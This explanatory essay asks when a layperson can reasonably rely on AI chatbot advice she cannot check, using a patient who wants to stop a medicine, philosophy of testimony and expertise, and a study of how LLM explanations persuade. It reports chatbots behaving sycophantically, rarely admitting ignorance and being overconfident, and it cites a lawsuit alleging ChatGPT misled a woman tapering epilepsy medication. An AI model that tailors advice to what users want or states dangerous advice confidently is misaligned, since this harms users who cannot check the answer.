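# Relying on AI advice one cannot check, and whether independent advice corrects over-reliance

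## What does it mean to depend on advice one cannot check?

Epistemic dependence is believing something on someone else's word because one lacks the evidence or skill to check it. Nearly everyone does this every day. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, mentions deferring to others on whether climate change is pressing, whether a lump is a health concern and why the car is making a strange noise. Until recently the source was a person or something a person had written, but increasingly it is a chatbot, an AI program that answers questions in ordinary language. Philosophers since Plato have asked when it is reasonable to trust an expert whose claims one cannot judge, and part of their answer is to consult someone else as well.

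Suppose a patient with no medical training takes a daily medicine for a long-term condition. The side effects bother her, so she asks a chatbot whether she can stop. The chatbot answers that she can, and gives her a schedule for lowering the dose and an explanation that sounds competent. She considers asking her doctor too. She would understand both answers, but she does not know enough to tell whether either is right.

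Her situation is common. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. In a poll by West Health, 46% of those who had used AI for health questions in the previous 30 days had asked about the side effects of medicines. About 42% of those who used AI for advice on physical health did not follow up with a professional, according to KFF figures cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*. Among adults earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% told West Health that they used AI because they could not pay for a visit.

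The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT while tapering off her epilepsy drug and died. Her parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot misled her.

### Hardwig's argument

The modern discussion goes back to the American philosopher John Hardwig. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he noticed that he believed many things without having evidence for them, where evidence means anything that counts toward establishing that a claim is true. These beliefs ranged from the link between smoking and lung cancer to the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat. He asked whether holding them made him irrational.

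Suppose an expert, A, has evidence that it is safe for a patient, B, to stop a medicine. B has no such evidence, but she has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, because she has grounds for thinking that A carried out the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe the claim herself. Her reasons are odd because they support the belief that A knows whether stopping is safe, but add nothing to the evidence about the drug itself. If people each cite the next person, the chain must end with someone who holds the evidence.

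Many later philosophers reject that last part of the analysis. They reply that a reliable person's assertion is itself evidence for what they assert, in the ordinary sense in which courts treat testimony as evidence. Hardwig anticipated this objection and thought most of his argument would survive it, provided one grants that B's reasons depend on A's. That seems right, because the patient's position is much the same whether or not one calls her grounds evidence. If the adviser had no good basis for the advice, her confidence in it has no good basis either.

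In this literature, a layperson is someone who cannot assess the reasons for a claim in a given field. Hardwig describes four gaps between such a person and an expert. The patient has not done the research on withdrawal from her medicine. She lacks the competence to do it and might never acquire it. She could not judge the quality of the studies if she saw them, and she might not even understand how they support the conclusion. Hardwig holds that her belief can still be rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

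His next step is the more provocative one. A responsible person, on a view Hardwig traces to Descartes and Kant, thinks for herself and escapes dependence wherever she can. Hardwig answers that anyone who did so across the board would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". In a footnote he applies this to patients, who should neither make their own diagnosis nor read up a little and then make it. A layperson may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are any good, because only the expert understands what bears on them. (Some later writers go further and hold that an authority's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons altogether, a view they call preemption.)

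Levy makes a similar argument against the slogan "do your own research", and would replace the ideal of intellectual autonomy with one of interdependence, in which thinking well mostly means thinking with other people. He also reports a counterpoint from the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, that someone who has worked through a question can deal better with an apparent counterargument than someone who took the answer on trust, because the second person cannot tell whether the adviser had already considered it. The patient who comes across an alarming forum post about her medicine, for example, does not know whether the chatbot's answer allows for the danger described there.

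Hardwig agrees that B can ask others about her adviser, A, as people do when they ask one physician about another. But if a third party, C, vouches for A, B has to take C's word, so she still depends on others. Likewise, the patient who takes the chatbot's answer to her doctor is relying on a second party whom she also cannot check. She is not checking the answer as a pharmacologist would.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias. He also concedes that when experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, the layperson must suspend belief or decide on a basis that is admittedly not rational. He calls what a patient should do with conflicting medical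 opinions an "often excruciating practical problem" and offers no solution.

### Must trust be earned, or is it the default?

Hardwig's formula requires the layperson to have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, but it leaves open how much the layperson must know about the expert beforehand. That question belongs to a wider dispute about testimony, which means learning something by being told it. Both sides accept that testimony is a source of knowledge. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary" than the kind that rests on other people's reports. The two sides disagree about how and when testimony provides knowledge.

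The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two positions on when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, following Hume, hold that she is justified only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony themselves. She must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning a standing reason to think the statement is false or unlikely to be true. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, do not require positive reasons. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what she is told until she acquires a defeater.

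The best objection to the default view is that it seems to permit gullibility, as when someone believes a random blogger merely because they have no reason to doubt the post. Critics of the demand for positive reasons do best by pointing to three-year-olds, who learn from their parents despite having no track record of their parents' reliability, and to the traveller who asks a stranger for directions and seems justified in believing the reply. Some philosophers combine the two views. Jennifer Lackey, for example, requires the hearer to have enough grounds that trusting is not irrational, and the speaker to be reliable in fact.

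For the patient the difference is practical. On the reductionist view she needs some ground for trusting the chatbot on medicines before she acts on its answer, and the fluency of the answer is a weak one. On the default view she may believe it until something tells against it, such as an earlier answer that turned out to be badly wrong. (Both views concern speakers, and it is open to dispute whether a chatbot is one.)

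The default right to trust people's word does not help the patient choose when her doctor says "keep taking it" and other advice contradicts this, which is when she most needs guidance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, observes that a hearer may be entitled at first to believe each of two speakers, but cannot be entitled to believe both once she sees that they contradict each other. What she should then believe depends on what she can find out about the speakers or about the opinions of others.

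### Why the expert case is harder

Much everyday testimony is easy to test. A friend who claims to have a new puppy can show it, and a traveller who is told that a hotel is three blocks away can walk there and see. Goldman gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a bystander describes the passing traffic. The listener can discover that the bystander is wearing a blindfold just by opening his eyes.

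A layperson often has no direct way to check what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field of expertise and the layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. She may not understand the statement at all, as with one about a drug's half-life. She may also understand it perfectly well and still be unable to assess it, as when she is told of a drug that "you can safely stop over two weeks". Statements of the second kind are probably more dangerous in a chatbot's answer, because people easily mistake understanding a sentence for being able to judge it. She cannot safely test this advice by following it either, because stopping might harm her.

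Judging the adviser is hard for the same reason as judging the advice. Hardwig thought he might spot the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his own doctor was incompetent. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The researcher Kopka also raises the problem with medical chatbots in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, saying that a user who lacks expertise has "no way to judge" whether an answer is right.

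Goldman considers this too bleak as a general verdict on experts. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's, and he proposes several kinds of evidence she can use, including past track records.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is following advice more than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance is following it less. These definitions describe a habit of trust, but experimenters usually need something they can count, so most studies define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

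A person can over-rely on advice in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose the chatbot is right on 900 of 1,000 questions like the patient's, and she would be right on 600 by guessing. If she cannot tell the good answers from the bad, following the chatbot every time is the best she can do alone. Experimenters would still count the 100 wrong answers she followed as over-reliance. Hardwig accepts the corresponding point about experts, that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something false. Conversely, a patient who blindly trusts a poor chatbot and happens to get a correct answer has relied too much, though a study that counts errors would not show it.

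However, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. That is a reason to scrutinise advice where one can, but it is less help to the patient, who cannot follow the reasoning far enough to find a mistake in it.

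### What a second source could do

A second opinion is a verdict on the same question from another source, human or machine. Its value depends heavily on whether the sources are independent, meaning that if we already know the true answer, knowing one source's verdict does not help predict the other's. The definition takes the true answer as known because two good advisers will often agree simply by both being right. Suppose that stopping the medicine is dangerous and the chatbot has called it safe. The chatbot and the doctor are independent on this question if the chatbot's error makes the doctor no more likely to call it safe. They would not be independent if both had relied on the same outdated leaflet, since it could lead them to the same error.

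An independent second source might show the patient that the first answer may be wrong, and it might also show which of the two answers is right. These are easy to confuse because a doctor often does both in one conversation.

Suppose again that the chatbot is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that a second source is also wrong on 100, independently. Both will be wrong on about 10 questions, leaving about 90 on which only the chatbot is wrong and 90 on which only the second source is. A patient who asks both will therefore see them disagree on 90 of the chatbot's 100 errors, so disagreement is a very good warning that the chatbot may be wrong. But she will see 180 disagreements in all, and the chatbot will be right in half of them, so without other information she can do no better than chance at telling which source is right.

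Suppose the second source is instead a doctor who errs on only 20 of the 1,000. Only the chatbot is wrong on 98 and only the doctor on 18, so when they disagree the doctor is right about 84% of the time. Disagreement now exposes 98 of the chatbot's errors, barely more than the 90 before. But siding with the doctor now improves the patient's odds, and she can take advantage of that only if she has some reason to believe that the doctor is the better source. A source that repeated all of the chatbot's errors would expose none of them, however accurate it was overall.

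A second source can therefore reveal an error only if it goes wrong on different questions from the first. To settle which source is right, the patient needs a reason to trust one over the other, or further evidence. If she has no such reason, Hardwig advises her to suspend belief, but she must still decide tonight whether to take the tablet. Even then, the disagreement is useful if she learns of it in time, because it gives her a reason to ask a pharmacist or a specialist before she changes the dose.

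## Is an AI's answer an adviser's testimony or an instrument's reading?

Hardwig, Goldman and the philosophers of testimony wrote about people telling each other things. A chatbot also produces sentences, but it may have more in common with the patient's blood-pressure monitor than with her doctor. In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) asks whether learning from a robot is more like learning from a conversation or more like learning from a calculator or a sundial. He adds that the answer often has social and legal consequences.

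The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the doctor wrongly tells the patient that she can stop her medicine over two weeks. She can ask him why he thought so, blame him if he was careless, and believe him less readily next time. If the monitor reads too low, she can compare it with another one and correct for the error, but it would be odd to resent the monitor, which can be wrong but cannot lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who takes a speaker's word grants authority to a person who could do either.

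The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls accounts of trust "thick" when they follow Baier in requiring that the trusted party can bear moral responsibility. On a "thin" account, trusting something is little more than relying on it and believing it will perform, so one can trust a machine. Some of the disagreement over whether to trust AI is about which of these two meanings "trust" has.

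### The case against AI testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify: a testifier must intend to inform, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing one can trust. On this view, chatbots meet none of these conditions.

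The requirement of an intention looks the weakest. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, though Plath did not write them for publication. Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony allows for this, because it requires only that a hearer reasonably takes a communication to convey information. That seems to include chatbots, but Lackey excludes them by holding that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have desires, goals and motives. Elizabeth Fricker similarly calls automated train announcements "fake testimony". Yet she grants that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated keeps her basis for believing it. If so, the passenger does not need a testifier to have a basis for her belief.

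The difference in responsibility is harder to dismiss. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) describes it as an article of faith in AI ethics that responsibility always comes back to human beings. Responsibility matters to a hearer because a person who expects to answer for a statement has a motive to get it right. A doctor unsure how quickly to lower a dose, for example, has reason to look it up or admit he does not know.

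*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about reputation. People who assert something risk some of their reputation, and others keep rough track of who is reliable about what. Listeners can also cross-examine them and trace a claim back to whoever first made it. TsviBT argues that none of this is true of the language models behind chatbots, and that they admit ignorance much less often than people do when asked about a specialised topic.

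TsviBT is mainly complaining about people who publish machine-written text as their own, and the complaint applies less well to a live conversation. The patient can ask the chatbot follow-up questions and may catch it in a contradiction, but she cannot assume that its explanation describes how it arrived at the first answer. The developer's reputation depends on the chatbot's answers as a whole, though hardly on this one.

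Someone who accepts the case against AI testimony would tell the patient to ask who vouches for the schedule. If nobody does, the schedule may still be correct, but she has no one's word that stopping is safe and should look for a person who will give theirs.

### Is reliability enough?

The main reply is that she only needs a source that is usually right. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and on that basis Wheeler argues that at least some robots can testify. In a parallel dispute about human speakers, Fricker thinks a speaker must know what she passes on, while Lackey, in *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*, raises problems for that view and the arguments behind it. Lackey's position shows that one can treat reliability as central to testimony and still apply the word only to persons.

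On the reliabilist view, the patient should ask how often the chatbot is right about questions like hers, which may differ from how often it is right overall. Suppose testers ask it 500 questions about stopping medicines and it gets 460 right, or 92%. If 50 of those questions concerned her type of drug and it got only 30 of them right, the figure she needs is 60%. A thermometer, too, may be accurate at room temperature and inaccurate near boiling point. But a chatbot accepts any question in any wording, so testers can cover only a small part of its range.

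A chatbot can also go wrong in a way that a thermometer does not, by fitting its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the features that bear on whether people may rely on an AI system. If the patient tells the chatbot that she is desperate to stop, that might change its answer.

Freiman proposes a category between the two. His *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023) rejected both classifications. He argued that the instrument model covers signs and indicators and so does not account for a chatbot's producing sentences, while the testimony model assumes a human speaker. He called beliefs acquired from a chatbot "technology-based". The 2024 paper develops this idea into "AI-testimony", which has three conditions. The output must state a proposition or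 allow the hearer to infer one. An AI must have generated it, with no person directly involved in producing or delivering it. And the user must experience it much as she would a person's testimony, which is a matter of degree.

Under these conditions, a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction does not give AI-testimony, because a person composed the message beforehand. Neither does a phone that reads out a brother's text, because the testimony is still the brother's. A virtual assistant that assembles a sentence about vaccine doses from a public database does give AI-testimony, and so would the patient's chatbot.

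The category describes her situation well, but it gives her little help in deciding what to believe. Freiman's formal definition says that a user gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, that would credit her with knowledge if an unreliable chatbot happened to be right. The definition needs a further condition about reliability, or about the user's grounds for belief. More usefully, Freiman suggests shifting questions of trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. The patient would then ask who built the chatbot and what they did to make its medical answers accurate. He concedes that with so many people involved it may be hard to say who is responsible for a given error, and he leaves the problem open.

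Bell doubts that new concepts help much. He proposes treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, purely as a model, to work out when to rely on it. The patient could start with the questions she would ask about a doctor and drop those that do not apply to an AI. She would keep "Has it been right about this before?" but drop "Would it be ashamed to mislead me?" However, it is hard to know which questions to drop, and deciding brings back much of the original dispute.

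### Koskinen and the missing accountable person

Scientists also depend on results they cannot check. Koskinen starts by accepting what she calls the "necessary trust view", that modern research teams can function only because their members trust one another in the thick sense. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis trusts that the statistician was honest and careful, and that any trade-offs between risks were acceptable. Training, peer review and records that permit later checks give grounds for this trust, although each requires some trust in the people who do the checking.

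Instruments fit this picture as long as someone vouches for them. A scientist who does not understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person if she does not know everything relevant about how it works. Usually she could learn, but the process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes that impossible, for instance because the computation is too fast and complex for a human mind to follow.

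Koskinen argues that many AI systems are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers, and that no accountable person fully understands them. Scientists' trust in such a system therefore cannot rest, as it should, on trust in a responsible expert who understands it. She calls these systems "quasi-agents" because scientists depend on them as they previously depended only on colleagues, yet cannot hold them to account. Hardwig required that a chain of people citing one another end with someone who has the evidence, and Koskinen objects that there is no such person when the chain runs through an opaque AI system.

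One of her examples is a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. With the patch in view, a classifier labels almost any scene a toaster. A scientist will probably notice if the system mistakes a seagull for a toaster, but she may miss a less absurd error. The patient's situation is like the second case, because she cannot tell a dangerous schedule for lowering the dose from a safe one.

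Defenders of AI often answer that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen replies that scientists accept a claim because it has a public justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in a scientist's head, and that the output of an opaque system may have no such justification. But if the chatbot's schedule for the patient matches a published guideline based on trials, it has a public justification, however the chatbot produced it. By Koskinen's argument, the patient should ask whether an accountable person can supply that justification, and a pharmacist might well be able to.

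Several philosophers think Koskinen asks for too much. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can be responsible for systems they do not fully understand, and that some uncertainty is inevitable in entirely human research as well. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, and argues that scientists may rely on it if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and found it reliable for the purpose. The same disagreement appears in the wider debate, where Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis can be enough for trusting an AI nobody can explain, against Fan's objection that opacity rules it out.

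The AlphaFold2 reply is persuasive about reliability. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. The reply still leaves people accountable, but those people are now the testers, so the patient has to ask who tested the chatbot on questions about stopping medicines and whether they deserve trust.

It is weaker on Koskinen's point about value judgements. Any schedule for coming off a medicine balances relief from side effects against the risk that the illness returns. The patient cannot learn from a test score who chose that balance, or whether she would accept it.

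### Boisseau against the expert analogy

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. This challenges an argument that Koskinen's critics might welcome. According to that argument, laypeople reasonably trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, so it is unfair to refuse an AI system the same trust because it is opaque. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also criticised the "unscrupulous" presentation of AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

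Humphreys's distinction gives one reason to agree with her. The doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but another doctor could question him and follow most of it. The patient also knows that he had to qualify and that he can lose his licence, so her trust is not blind. Anyone who draws the analogy therefore underestimates the grounds people have for trusting experts, and then argues for trusting machines on the same terms.

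Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than the person consulting it to get the truth in some field. Majszak and Sartori find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI is a new kind of case, to which both "scientific instrument" and "expert" might apply.

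This is less strange than it sounds, because some instruments have changed. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes "learned measurement instruments", which learn from data how to turn an input into a measurement, whereas older instruments used a fixed function with a physical rationale. But Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise, because it lacks the understanding that expertise needs. They would trust the combination of a human and an AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is closer to Majszak and Sartori in holding that demonstrated reliability can make some systems authorities, which raises the question of how far to defer to them.

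Majszak and Sartori are right that authority does not require everything that makes a human expert. A source can be much better placed than the patient to answer a question without understanding anything. But it does not follow that her chatbot is an authority on her medicine, either from the fact that some AI could be an authority or from her trust in a doctor whose reasoning she cannot follow. On Boisseau's view, she should ask what reason she has to believe this system, independent of her trust in doctors. Majszak and Sartori's view implies that she should ask what shows that it is much better placed than she is on this question, though in practice the same evidence would answer both questions.

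### Second opinions from speakers and instruments

An independent second source exposes some of the first source's errors, and how many depends only on the two error rates, whether the sources are two doctors, two chatbots or one of each. This is true whether an AI's answer is testimony or an instrument's reading, and in either case the patient still needs grounds for ranking the sources when they disagree.

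Hidden common sources are also a problem on either view. In TsviBT's example, David thinks badly of Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Similarly, if a technician adjusted two monitors against the same faulty gauge, both would mislead the patient in the same way. On either view, she has to ask where the chatbot's answer and the second opinion came from. People can often tell her where they got a claim, but TsviBT complains that text from language models consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses".

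The classification does affect what else a second opinion can give the patient. A pharmacist who reviews and approves the schedule takes responsibility for that judgement, and so has a reason to be careful that no machine has. But if the pharmacist consults the same outdated leaflet that caused the chatbot's error, the patient gains someone to hold to account and still learns nothing new about whether stopping is safe. A drug database built from separate records might expose the mistake, though she could not blame the database if it were wrong. Her best choice is a pharmacist who checks the schedule against a different source from the chatbot's.

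## How can a layperson judge whether an AI's advice deserves trust?

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that she can stop her medicine over two weeks, and her doctor tells her to keep taking it. She cannot settle the question herself, so she has to judge the advisers. Goldman, writing about human experts, lists five sources of evidence that could justify a layperson in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more than the other: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The patient can look for the same evidence about a chatbot, but much of it is harder to get or easier to misread.

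### The arguments an adviser gives

The patient can rarely assess an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks she may still learn something from how the experts argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers her points. The patient cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but they suggest that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from mere skill in debate. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them.

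Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can tell a genuine expert from a well-prepared debater. He expects the debater to outshine the expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because it can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not its original advice was right. A doctor usually needs years to acquire such answers, so one who has them ready has probably studied the subject.

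Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a language model's explanations help people who cannot check its answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a base payment of three dollars, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

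The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
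|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14. The reasoning trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and the people who saw it judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest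 (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) among those who saw both sides.

The study was also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

The participants' sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The patient should therefore be wary of taking an explanation that seems clear to her as a sign that the chatbot is right.

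Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage people from asking chatbots for reasons at all, because people mistake the displayed reasoning for an account of how the system reached its answer. That seems too strong, since in the experiment every group that saw an explanation judged at least slightly better than the group that saw none. If the patient asks for reasons, she should also ask for the case against the advice. The evidence that this helps is limited, but asking takes almost no effort.

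### Agreement and certification

The patient could also check whether other doctors agree with hers. Goldman holds that further opinions add weight only if they don't merely repeat one another, though Coady disputes the general principle behind this in *When experts disagree*. If her advice comes from a chatbot, it is less clear whose agreement she should look for. Other chatbots are the easiest to ask, but she would need to know how correlated their errors are.

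Certification lets a layperson rely on people who have already examined the adviser. In Goldman's account, authorities certify a trainee once they are satisfied that she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they take to be the basic facts of the field. A patient can rely on her doctor's examiners without understanding the examination. She also relies on the fact that someone who passes has usually learned much more than the questions covered.

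An AI's nearest equivalent to an examination is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as the medical questions in MedQA. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison between systems, but a good score supports a narrower conclusion than a doctor's licence does. A doctor who can answer written questions about stopping medicines will normally also notice when a patient has left out something important, but an AI with the same score may not. Lack and colleagues call inferring general competence from success on a narrow task a "fallacy of composition". They cite a systematic review that found very few of the studies claiming AI had outperformed clinicians were designed in a way that could support the claim.

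Using a fixed set of questions creates two other problems. If the questions were public when the developer trained the system, its score may partly reflect memorized answers. The system could also lose marks for giving current advice if medical guidance on the patient's drug has changed since the benchmark was written.

An audit can go further. The auditor, ideally someone the developer does not control, examines the system and how the developer tests it. The auditor might try to provoke dangerous answers, for instance by posing as a patient who mentions a serious condition only in passing. But an actual patient learns little from a favourable audit unless she knows what the auditor examined, who paid for it, and whether it covered the version she is using.

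*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria that such appraisals could apply: competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. The criteria are meant for AI systems that can pursue knowledge-related goals without continuous human input and that shape what people believe.

To establish competence, they would have experts supervise tests on complex human tasks before developers deploy a system widely, with agreed thresholds for each field. A competent system would also have to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its knowledge up to date. For example, the patient's chatbot should be able to tell her whether doctors agree on how quickly to lower the dose and, if they do not, whether that is because nobody has run the trials.

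Falsifiability requires that people can find out when the system is wrong. The system should provide a record of its evidence and tools, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. The patient cannot judge whether two weeks is long enough, but if the chatbot adds that the schedule is unsafe for people with kidney disease, she can tell whether that warning applies to her. The chatbot might still leave out the condition that matters in her case.

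For Marchal and colleagues, virtuous behaviour includes avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and revising a view when the evidence changes. They require the system only to behave reliably as an honest adviser would, not to have any inner honesty.

These are sensible standards, but they are mostly goals for developers and evaluators, and the patient could not run the tests. The paper acknowledges that current systems fall short, partly because they are often overconfident. Its authors all work for Google, which develops AI systems. That is a reason to want someone else to decide whether a system meets the criteria, but not to reject the criteria themselves. The paper proposes that the public should help set the acceptable level of error in fields such as medicine and law.

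### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other is easier to believe. Goldman adds that interests can also distort the views of sincere people. He cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap gives a layperson who knows nothing else about two analyses a reason to prefer the independent one, and she can often find out who paid for each. It does not show which conclusions were correct, since companies may choose to fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well.

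The company behind a chatbot probably does not care whether the patient stops this particular medicine, but it does want her to like the answers and come back. Palod and colleagues suspect that training models to produce responses people like helps make their explanations so persuasive. The same training can encourage sycophancy. The patient may still think the chatbot more impartial than a doctor who earns a fee for each visit, because it has no salary or reputation to protect.

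A doctor's conflict of interest is often personal, so the patient can go to another doctor who does not share it. But a developer's commercial incentives may influence its system's answers to all users, and rival developers have similar incentives. An AI user's situation is therefore closer to the case Goldman considers hardest for a layperson, in which most of a field shares the same bias and she has no unbiased source for comparison.

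Interests are hard to weigh even when they are known. Levy notes that people who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of protecting their grants, while the scientists' defenders point to the deniers' financial incentives. He believes the two cases differ greatly, but argues that a layperson who is unsure whom to trust will struggle to show that they do. The patient could likewise suspect the doctor's fee as much as the developer's profits, and she cannot tell which has affected the advice more just by knowing about both.

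### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence, but it is not obvious how a layperson could use it. Someone who cannot tell whether an adviser's current advice is right may be just as unable to tell whether the past advice was right.

His answer is that laypeople can check some claims later. One example is the prediction of an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and they come true, laypeople can infer that she has a way of knowing that they lack, without understanding it. They can also judge a repairer by whether the air conditioning works again. The inference is strongest when there were many possible answers, because luck is then an unlikely explanation, as when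 a doctor picks one effective medicine out of thousands.

Much expert advice never gets such a clear test. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The patient faces the same problem. Suppose that 99 of 100 people stay well on a careful schedule for stopping her medicine, and 90 of 100 stay well on a careless one. If she follows the chatbot's schedule and stays well, she has learned very little about whether the schedule was careful.

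Lack and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner can compare the prediction with the clock after every wash and soon learns how far to trust it. A chatbot's reliability varies with the question, and users seldom check its answers. The paper cites a figure that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to a source. A confident but dangerous schedule for stopping a medicine would not look like the breakdowns Levy says he can easily spot, in which ChatGPT produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all.

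An AI's track record should in one respect be easier to establish than a person's, because testers can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and publish the results. Nobody could do that with every doctor, and Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look up the past performance of rival expert witnesses. But a chatbot's overall score may not be the one a layperson needs.

Suppose testers ask the chatbot 900 questions about common problems and 100 about rare ones. It gets 882 of the common questions right (98%) and 68 of the rare ones (68%), so its overall score is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A user who sees only the overall score expects the chatbot to be wrong one time in 20. The actual error rate is one in 50 if her question is about a common problem and nearly one in three if it is about a rare one.

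Her own experience could mislead her just as badly. If she has asked the chatbot 20 common questions, there is about a 67% chance that every answer was right. She may then be very confident in its answer to a rare question, even though its record on common questions is almost no evidence of how well it answers rare ones.

Separate scores for common and rare questions would help a layperson if she knows which kind she is asking. "Can I stop taking this tablet?" sounds ordinary, but it may be an unusual question for someone who also takes two other medicines. The patient might not notice that, though a pharmacist probably would.

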